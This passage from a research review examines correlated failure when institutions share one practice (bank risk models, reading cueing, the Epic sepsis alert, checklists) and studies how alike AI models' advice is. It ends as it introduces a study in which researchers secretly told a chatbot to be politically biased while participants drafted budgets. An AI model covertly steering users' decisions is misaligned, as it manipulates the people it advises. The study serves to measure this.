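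## Cases in which many institutions shared one practice

Most of the field studies recorded who adopted a practice but not whether its users then failed together. Three well-known cases of failure provide some evidence of what happened to users: banks' reliance on similar risk models before 2008, a flawed method of teaching reading in US schools, and an automated sepsis alert in US hospitals. They are mainly relevant to the last two links in the chain, whether a common shock exposes a weakness in a shared practice and whether local correction comes too late. No AI adviser recommended the practice in any of these cases.

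People study these cases because the practices failed, so the cases cannot show how often shared practices fail. Suppose 1,000 practices spread widely and 20 of them fail badly. If researchers and journalists write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 980, 60% of the practices they write about are failures, although the true rate is 2%. Looking only at failures can also be misleading about causes. All three practices had the backing of trusted authorities, but so did two medical checklists that hospitals adopted just as uniformly without any such failure.

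### Risk models and credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, large banks measured risk with value-at-risk models, which use past prices to estimate a loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The models could use as little as one year of past prices. To judge mortgage securities, which bundle many home loans together, banks relied heavily on three rating agencies. Capital rules encouraged this by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

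The models and the ratings had a similar weakness. The models relied on recent prices, which came from calm years, and the agencies gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year. Having three agencies added little variety because all three made much the same mistake.

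In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May examine why sensible choices by each bank could endanger all of them. They observe that banks all spread their risks in the same way and came to resemble one another in how they borrowed, what they bought and which models they used.

A small version of their model has two banks and two unrelated assets. Suppose each asset's future value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a bank fails if its holdings end up worth less than 0.05. If the banks hold different assets, each bank has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

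If each bank instead holds half of each asset, a bank fails only when the two values add up to less than 0.1. On a graph with one asset's value on each axis, those outcomes form a triangle with two sides of length 0.1, so their probability is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.5%. Each bank is now one-tenth as likely to fail, but the banks always fail together, and the chance of both failing has doubled. With N banks and N assets, let ε be the probability that any one asset falls far enough to ruin a bank that holds only that asset. Dividing every asset equally among the banks raises the chance that they all fail from ε^N to (Nε)^N / N!. For five banks and an ε of 0.05, that chance rises 26-fold, from one in 3.2 million to about one in 123,000.

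The same arithmetic supports diversification more strongly than Haldane and May's warning suggests. In the two-bank case, identical holdings cut the expected number of failures from 0.1 to 0.01. A regulator should prefer separate holdings only if losing both banks would do more than 38 times as much damage as losing one. That is possible in banking, where a general collapse can stop lending to the whole economy, but it is a high threshold.

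Banks can also diversify without becoming identical. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) propose that regulators encourage "diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks over a different mix of assets. If the example had four assets and each bank held a different pair, each bank's risk would still be 0.5%, but both would fail together once in 40,000 times instead of once in 200.

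Real banks also make each other's losses worse. When a bank in trouble sells assets quickly, their price falls, which hurts every other bank that owns them. Haldane and May point out that such shocks grow as more banks fail. Similar risk models can add to the selling, because the banks that use them all get higher risk estimates after a price fall and so have reason to sell at about the same time. Hospitals that share a bad triage rule have no close equivalent to this effect, although a failing hospital does send patients to its neighbors.

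The evidence that sameness caused the crisis is weaker than the theory. Haldane and May offer "tentative evidence" by comparing the world's five largest banks with the five largest hedge funds. The banks' assets had become more concentrated and the banks were in trouble, while the hedge funds were more varied and did better. This comparison cannot settle the question because it covers only ten firms, which differ in many other ways. The physicist Neil Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, objected that nobody should base policy on such toy models without first testing them statistically.

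The affected institutions are also hard to count. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation recorded 465 US bank failures from 2008 to 2012, but most were small lenders that had bad property loans and did not depend on the large banks' trading models. The shared models and ratings mattered most at a few dozen very large firms.

Staff at those firms had little reason to object while profits were high, and a bank that held extra capital against highly rated securities would have earned less than its rivals. Some large firms nevertheless built their own expertise in valuing mortgage securities. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank regulators from several countries, found in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) that these firms generally fared better than those that relied on the agencies' ratings. Variety in judgment therefore seems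 to have protected some firms, though they may also have been better managed in other ways.

### Teaching children to guess words

In *Reading: A Psycholinguistic Guessing Game* (1967), the education researcher Kenneth Goodman argued that skilled readers predict words from context and use only as many letters as they need to check the prediction. Teachers turned this idea into a method called cueing. When a child gets stuck on a word, the teacher suggests looking at the picture or thinking of a word that would make sense. Under this method, a child who reads "pony" for "horse" has partly succeeded, because the meaning fits.

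Later research found that skilled readers recognize words mainly from their letters, and that weak readers depend more on context because they cannot decode words quickly. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, which Congress had asked to review the evidence, concluded that systematic phonics (teaching the links between letters and sounds in a planned order) helped children learn to read. Cueing stayed popular for another two decades. In a 2019 survey by the Education Week Research Center, 75% of teachers of early reading and 65% of education professors said they taught it.

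Cueing spread partly through professors, who taught it to teachers in training. Teachers then met it again in workshops and in the curriculum their district bought. This resembles the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. One widely used curriculum was Units of Study, by Lucy Calkins of Columbia University's Teachers College. Calkins estimated in 2022 that a quarter of the country's 67,000 elementary schools used it.

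The method's weakness was hard for teachers to see, even though they watched their pupils read every day. Books for beginners often repeat one sentence pattern and illustrate the word that changes, so a child can guess almost every word correctly. The trouble appears a few years later, when the books have no pictures and use more words, and by then the child has a different teacher. Some assessments that schools used with these curricula relied on the same kind of predictable books. Phonics tutoring that parents paid for also hid part of the problem, because schools saw only that the tutored children had learned to read.

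Even good studies could mislead if they ended too soon. Reading Recovery is a tutoring program for struggling first graders that included cueing. In a randomized trial with nearly 7,000 children, those who received the tutoring read substantially better after a few months. Researchers later compared children just above and just below the program's entry cutoff, and those who had been tutored did worse on state tests in third and fourth grade. The researchers had lost track of many of the children by then, so this finding is less certain than the first.

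Emily Hanford's reporting for APM Reports, especially the podcast *Sold a Story* (2022), brought the research to a wide audience. Calkins added more phonics to Units of Study in 2022, New York City began replacing it in 2023, and several states, including Arkansas, Indiana and Ohio, banned cueing. How much harm the method did is still unclear, because many teachers combined it with phonics and national test scores also reflect poverty, absence and other influences on reading.

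More variety would have helped only if someone had compared the results. Some of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States taught phonics throughout, but few districts tested their curriculum against a neighbor's. Mississippi later provided a visible comparison. A 2013 law introduced reading coaches, phonics training for teachers, and a rule that held back third graders who could not read. The state's average fourth-grade reading score then rose from 209 to 219 by 2019, reaching about the national average. Other states copied parts of the program, although nobody knows how much each part contributed.

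The correction has also produced uniformity. New York City told its 32 local districts to choose from three reading curricula, and most chose the same one.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from the hospital's electronic records and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals shared the practice of relying on the model, although it scores individual patients and so is not an AI adviser.

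Predictive AI spread to many hospitals through the company that already supplied their records software. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found in a 2024 survey that 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from their records vendor. Among customers of the largest vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it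 raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only predictions made before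 anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 result, objecting that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had used a different definition of sepsis. Calibration might well have reduced unhelpful alerts, but other hospitals also got weak results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sets of results and found an average AUROC of 0.65, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

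The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so large specialist hospitals may have benefited least from it.

The COVID-19 pandemic then hit many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. This share would have risen anyway, because hospitals had canceled planned operations and so had fewer and sicker patients. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

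Of the three cases, this is the clearest sign of one shock disrupting a shared tool in many places at once. It does not show correlated failure, because the researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. They also did not compare these hospitals with others that used different alert systems, which the same wave of very sick patients might have disrupted just as much. The share of patients with alerts rose at most large hospitals but varied more among small ones.

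Local staff noticed the excess alerts much sooner than the missed cases. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about too many alerts, and the hospital paused them within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. The 2021 validation that documented the missed cases covered hospitalizations beginning in December 2018, and its results appeared two and a half years after that date. Missed cases are harder to notice because they don't interrupt anyone with an alert, and staff who later find the sepsis themselves may never realize that the model missed it. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the tool, and no central system collected reports of its failures.

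Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had each retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. False alarms are still common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

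The four systems needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so a single national threshold would have worked badly for some of them. A shared method with local settings did better than a shared method alone, although Epic also changed the model, and nobody tested the new version without retraining. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

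Local testing has become more common but is not universal. Healthcare Dive reports a study in which 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data. In ONC's 2024 survey, 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy.

### Two checklists

A shared practice can also coincide with fewer failures. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that adopted the same five steps for catheters placed in large veins. Doctors washed their hands, covered the patient with sterile drapes, cleaned the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoided veins in the groin where possible and removed catheters that patients no longer needed. A nurse with a checklist could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

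The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. For the average unit, which had about 190 catheter-days a month, that is a drop from about 18 infections a year to 3. Each unit regularly received its own figures, so it could see the change.

The study had no control group, so the checklist may not have caused all of the fall in infections. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) found that infections also fell when intensive care units in England tried a similar program, but that they were already falling in units that had not yet started it. Even so, the Michigan results show no sign that uniform practice did harm.

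Ontario's experience with a different checklist, for surgery, was less encouraging. In an earlier study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once surgical teams began to confirm the patient's identity, the planned operation and other safety points aloud. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and almost all soon reported using it nearly every time.

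*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have reduced deaths a little, but not by almost half, as in the earlier study. Because the province tracked the form, hospitals may have filled it in without changing how their teams worked.

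No single hospital could have discovered this from its own patients' deaths. The average hospital performed about 1,080 of these operations in three months, so the rates correspond to 7.7 deaths before and 7.0 after. Chance alone typically changes such a count by two or three.

### Why some shared practices failed and others did not

| Practice | What local staff could readily observe | When a weakness could become visible | How much the right practice varies by place |
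|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models and ratings | Daily gains and losses | When house prices fell nationwide | Moderately, with each bank's holdings |
| Cueing | Progress on easy books | After two or three years | Probably little |
| Epic sepsis alert | Number of alerts | Within weeks for excess alerts, years for missed cases | A lot |
| Catheter checklist | Infections | Within months | Little |
| Surgical checklist | Whether staff used it | Only with many hospitals' data | Unclear |

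The catheter program had the most favorable conditions. Staff measured the outcome they cared about, they got results quickly, and clean skin prevents infection in much the same way in every hospital. With only five cases, nobody can tell which of these conditions mattered most.

Differences between places explain only some of these failures. They mattered for the sepsis alert, but cueing seems to have been a poor method almost everywhere, so adapting it to each district would not have fixed it. Ontario lacked useful local feedback but still avoided disaster, probably because reading out a checklist rarely harms anyone.

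Fast feedback does not always protect institutions, as banking shows. Traders knew their gains and losses every day, but years of daily results from a rising housing market contained little information about what would happen if prices fell nationwide. Better monitoring can expose a weakness that does damage all the time, as with missed sepsis cases, but not one that does no damage until a rare shock, as with the triage rule and the new virus. Institutions can limit the harm from such a shock only by testing their practice against imagined shocks beforehand, or by having nearby institutions that use a different practice.

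## Tests of AI advice: how similar it is across askers and models

Neighboring institutions are more likely to keep different practices if they receive different advice. Researchers can test how similar AI advice is by asking models questions and comparing the answers. These tests don't measure whether institutions would adopt similar practices as a result, because nobody has to act on the answers.

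AI advice can be alike in three ways. One model may give the same answer to organizations that described different circumstances, so in the triage example, a rural clinic and a trauma center get the same rule. One model may also give the same answer to several people who ask the same question, so two similar trauma centers get the same rule. Finally, models from different companies may give the same answer, so a hospital gains no variety by switching to another company's model.

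### Fashionable strategies for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose between pairs of business strategies. The seven pairs included offering a distinctive product or competing on low cost, and using technology to replace workers or to help them. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the tests covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 15,000 simulations.

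The researchers varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the wording of the prompt, such as an open question or a request for pros and cons. According to the summary of results in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, almost all the models recommended distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term plans, whatever the company. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore new opportunities or make the most of existing strengths. ChatGPT tended to favor exploring, while some other models tended to favor existing strengths. More detailed descriptions of the company changed the advice only modestly. When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both options.

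A model with a strong preference on each choice will recommend very similar strategies to different companies. Suppose it picks the fashionable option 95% of the time on each of the seven choices, regardless of the company. Two companies would then get the same answer to any one question about 90% of the time, and the same answers to all seven about half the time. If the model picked between the two options at random, all seven answers would match once in 128 times.

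Romasanta and colleagues trace the preference to the models' training text, where "differentiation" and "augmentation" sound good and "commoditization" sounds bad. If so, the models may have been responding partly to the labels. The preference often survived rewording, but the manager of a discount supermarket would probably ask how to cut prices rather than whether to commoditize. The study also can't show which advice was wrong, since nobody knows the best strategies for invented companies. Still, the same answer is unlikely to suit all of them, because a long-term plan is little use to a firm that will run out of cash in three months.

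*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar default, in which models repeatedly rank AI first when users ask what to invest in, what to study or which job to pursue. Such advice could therefore steer organizations with little else in common toward AI.

### Forty-eight social budgets

Governments could ask for advice on much larger decisions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had four models divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each prompt included the size of the budget and the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of more than two million refugees in Germany. The models split the money among 72 items in 12 areas. Each model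 did this six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one. The reference figure, which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán built from OECD and European Union statistics, is 40% to 45%. Housing got about 8.7%, against a reference of about 2%. The two researchers suggest that the models favor topics that are prominent in public debate over those that make up most of real budgets.

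However, the models' 12 areas include education, justice and the environment, while the reference covers only social protection, so any money a model gave to schools lowered its share for pensions. Within the five areas that appear on both lists (pensions, health, family, housing and employment), the models gave pensions about 25%, against about 49% in the reference. Their pension share is then about half the reference share instead of a little over a third, and their housing share is about six times the reference share instead of about four times.

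The layout of the task, which was the same for every model, may also explain some of their agreement. It listed five items under pensions and seven each under housing and employment. A model that gave every item the same amount would have put 6.9% into pensions and 9.7% into each of the other two areas. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8% in both countries, and the four-model averages were 8.7% for housing and 11.2% for employment, not far from those shares.

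The models recommended different budgets. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the budget, more than three times GPT-4o's share. Claude's and DeepSeek's average Spanish budgets had a correlation of 0.99, but DeepSeek gave pensions only 16.4%, which is about $36 billion less than Claude on a budget of $390 billion. Correlation compares the pattern of spending, so it can be close to 1 even when the amounts differ a lot.

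Only Claude changed its budget much between the two countries, cutting pensions to 19.7% for Germany and making health the largest area. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for both. This similarity may not be a fault, because European countries' real social budgets also have broadly similar structures. The sample was also small, at six runs per country. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so newer models may respond more to information about a country.

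### When one model repeats itself

The repeated runs also show how much the answers given to two officials with the same question might differ. A model's consistency depended on the question. Claude's share for Spanish pensions stayed between 24% and 26%, but its share for German pensions ranged from 15% to 26%, so one official in Berlin might have gotten about the same share as Claude gave for Spain, and another a much lower one. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24%.

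Open-ended questions allow more variety than a budget form. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions that real users had asked, such as requests for slogans, explanations or ideas. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers. Texts with very similar embeddings score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8.

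The numbers in an answer can vary more than its general message. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the same model recommended different amounts when asked the same question again, mainly because it wrote new advice each time. Other models, however, gave advice with very similar patterns. *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions* had AI models rank business models and compared their rankings with experts'. Individual AI rankings were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Much of the difference between single answers may therefore be random variation around a common view.

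Random variation in a model's advice can protect against a common shock. Suppose 100 hospitals each follow a model's advice on triage, and the model randomly recommends rule A 80% of the time and rule B 20% of the time. If rule A fails for a new virus but rule B works, about 20 hospitals still have a working rule that the others can copy. But because the model assigns the rules without regard to what suits each hospital, some hospitals given rule B may do worse in normal years than they would have with rule A.

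### When different companies' models agree

A health ministry that wanted variety might tell its hospitals to use models from several companies. That would help less if the models tended to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

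| Source of the answers | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The expected figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten possible answers instead of four. In both sets, models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared designs. If the pattern holds for advice, hospitals that each choose the best available model would get fewer mistakes than hospitals that choose carelessly, but their mistakes could be more alike.

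Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If two models both miss the question and choose independently, they will pick the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), close to the HELM figure. Models can also be marked wrong for the same answer because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and concluded that flaws in the test explained the agreement.

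Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had ranked applicants at random. But random ranking is again a weak baseline, because even firms that judged applicants independently and accurately would all reject the least suitable ones.

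Errors like these would matter in forecasting and trading as well as in advice. But requests for advice often have several good answers, so researchers also need to know how similar models' answers are on such questions. For the open-ended questions, Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both models used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

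Answers to unrelated questions score much lower, between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this range only gives a sense of scale. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whatever they recommend. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas to the same question, for example, if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

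Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled each answer's metaphor for time without using embeddings. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river. Only about 3% mentioned weaving, so they dispute an earlier description of the answers as two clusters, rivers and weavers. If anything, one idea in 90% of answers is more uniform than two large clusters. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so answers on other topics would probably look less uniform.

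Without answers from people, researchers can't tell whether the models are less varied than what they might replace. The river metaphor is old, and many people would use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. The comparisons that do include people suggest that AI answers are more alike than human ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that product ideas from separate AI sessions tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people.

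Models can still differ sharply in how they weigh the facts of a case. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared the weights that models gave to different factors with the weights implied by an organization's own decisions. Even within one field, some models matched the organization closely, while others tended to weigh the factors in the opposite direction. Neither a model's price nor its scores on general tests predicted how well it matched. Two hospitals using different models might therefore get different advice on a hard case, even if both models would write similar slogans.

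### Easy and hard questions

Models can agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and neither model's result on a question affects the other's.

| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 90% | 30% | 60% |
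| Both right | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| One right, one wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |

An analyst who knows only that each model is right 60% of the time would expect both to be right on 36 of the 100 questions and both to be wrong on 16, so their results would match on 52. The results actually match on 70. The extra 18 matches come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, but the analyst might wrongly attribute them to shared training data.

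*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies this correction to larger versions of the data that Kim and colleagues used. It estimates a difficulty for every answer option, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers. On HELM, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The correction can also hide real similarity, because the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own results. Suppose ten identical copies of one model all get the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Judging from these results alone, the 60 are trivially easy and the 40 are impossible, so difficulty explains all the agreement and the copies seem unrelated. If an unrelated model then answers 20 of the 40 correctly, those 20 no longer look impossible, and difficulty no longer fully explains why all ten copies missed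 them.

The same thing happened with real models. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* analyzed only OpenAI's models, they showed almost no excess agreement with one another. They began to show it as the paper added other companies' models. HELM's models may therefore be fairly independent, or they may be so alike that this data can't be used to detect the similarity. The Hugging Face set is more varied and gives a clearer answer. Its models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who built them than to which subjects they were good at, which suggests that some of the similarity is real.

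A sufficiently flexible model of question difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide in advance which causes of agreement they regard as harmless. Shared errors do the same immediate damage to a hospital whatever their cause. In the table, both models are wrong on 25 questions, rather than the 16 an analyst would expect from accuracy alone, so a second opinion catches fewer errors than expected. But the cause affects what a ministry should do. If a question is hard for every model and every expert, spreading hospitals across four advisers will not prevent many joint errors. If four models share a mistake because they were trained on the same flawed guideline, an adviser trained on other evidence might catch it.

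### Are models growing more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that models could become more alike as they improve. Patel, Crossman and colleagues tested this in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (August 2026), using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They found that answers from different companies' models had become more similar. They measured the distance between two answers as 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the newest. On the open-ended questions from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues also chose at random which model represented each company, and all 1,000 selections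 showed a decline.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026). They tested five model families, using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and compared the answers on 25 measures, including content, vocabulary, grammar and layout. In newer releases, answers from the same model were more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models were less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

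Many of those measures matter little for advice. The largest increase, 169%, was in how differently the models ended their answers, but a hospital gains no protection from consulting a second model if it recommends the same rule and differs only in ending with an offer of more help.

The measures of content are more relevant, but they give opposite results. Different models moved about 10% closer together between 2024 and 2026 when compared by embeddings of whole answers, in line with Patel and colleagues' finding. They moved about 10% further apart when compared by a method that looks for matching information sentence by sentence. Qiu and colleagues had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated more strongly with the sentence-level method (0.61) than with the whole-answer embeddings (0.42), so the sentence-level result probably deserves more weight.

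Both results could be right if models increasingly choose the same general approach but fill in different details. For example, two models might both recommend ranking patients by how hard they are breathing but set different oxygen levels for priority treatment. How much this remaining variety helps depends on the shock. The virus from the opening example would make both rules fail, while a faulty batch of oxygen monitors might cause trouble at only one of the two levels.

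The two studies also sampled different models. Patel and colleagues tested models from 12 companies, including those with the leading commercial models, but collected only one answer per question from each model. Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from each model, but their comparison over time included only models that anyone can download, and they caution that larger commercial models may behave differently. Neither study asked mainly for advice to organizations. The increase in repetition within each model may be the most relevant finding for a widely used adviser, since it affects organizations that all consult the same model.

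### The same advice where the right answer differs

Similar advice is often good. An adviser should tell every hospital to clean a patient's skin before inserting a catheter. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) says that, for models in general, uniform answers are the goal when it comes to safe behavior, but a model's uniform values can favor some cultures over others. Identical advice on practices is most clearly harmful when organizations need different answers.

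Personal investment advice is a clear example because advisers broadly agree on which facts should matter. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' recommendations depended mostly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate. Age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash had little effect. A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old who both say they can tolerate high risk might therefore get much the same portfolio, although the older client has far less time to recover from a crash. Neither client would notice the problem, because each portfolio looks reasonable until someone compares the advice given to many clients.

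Giving the models web search made each portfolio more diversified but also made the recommendations more similar across clients. Haldane and May described the same combination among banks before 2008.

*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) tested several models' advice on computing careers in ten African countries and found a similar problem. Some models recommended the same tools regardless of a country's infrastructure and overlooked national policies. Open-source models did somewhat better, and one of them, Llama, mentioned local companies and government programs.

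Researchers could test AI advice to organizations using the invented emergency departments from the simulations section. Adding door tests raised Hospital A's score by 25 points because it had a night laboratory, and lowered Hospital B's by 25 because it had none. They could describe many hospitals like A and equally many like B to three models, and ask whether each hospital should add door tests.

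| | Recommends door tests to hospitals like A | Recommends door tests to hospitals like B | Average change in score if all follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice for nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Random advice | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Advice that fits | 90% | 10% | +10 |

The second model gives more varied advice than the first but is no more helpful on average. Most of these studies measure similarity in ways that would not distinguish the second model from the third, since both recommend door tests to half of the hospitals. Researchers would also need to change details that should not matter, such as a hospital's name, and check that the advice stays the same.

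A model could pass this test and still recommend a practice with a hidden weakness, like the triage rule in the opening example. Researchers could look for such a weakness by asking several models for a triage rule, simulating outbreaks that the models' training data does not cover, and counting how often the rules fail in the same outbreak.

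## Deployed systems and users: whether people follow AI advice and grow alike

Similar advice matters only if people act on it, and even then it may not make them more alike. Suppose five cities spend 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of their spare funds on education. If an AI adviser persuades each city to add five percentage points, they all follow its advice but differ as much as before. If it instead persuades each city to move halfway toward 40%, the gap between the highest and lowest falls from 20 points to 10. The average rises by five points in both cases, so a study that reports only the average doesn't show whether the cities became more alike.

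### Playing mayor with a biased adviser

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, play the mayor of a city. Each participant divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, showed the budget to a chatbot, and sent it at least three messages before submitting a final version. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to be liberal, conservative or neutral, but did not tell the participants.

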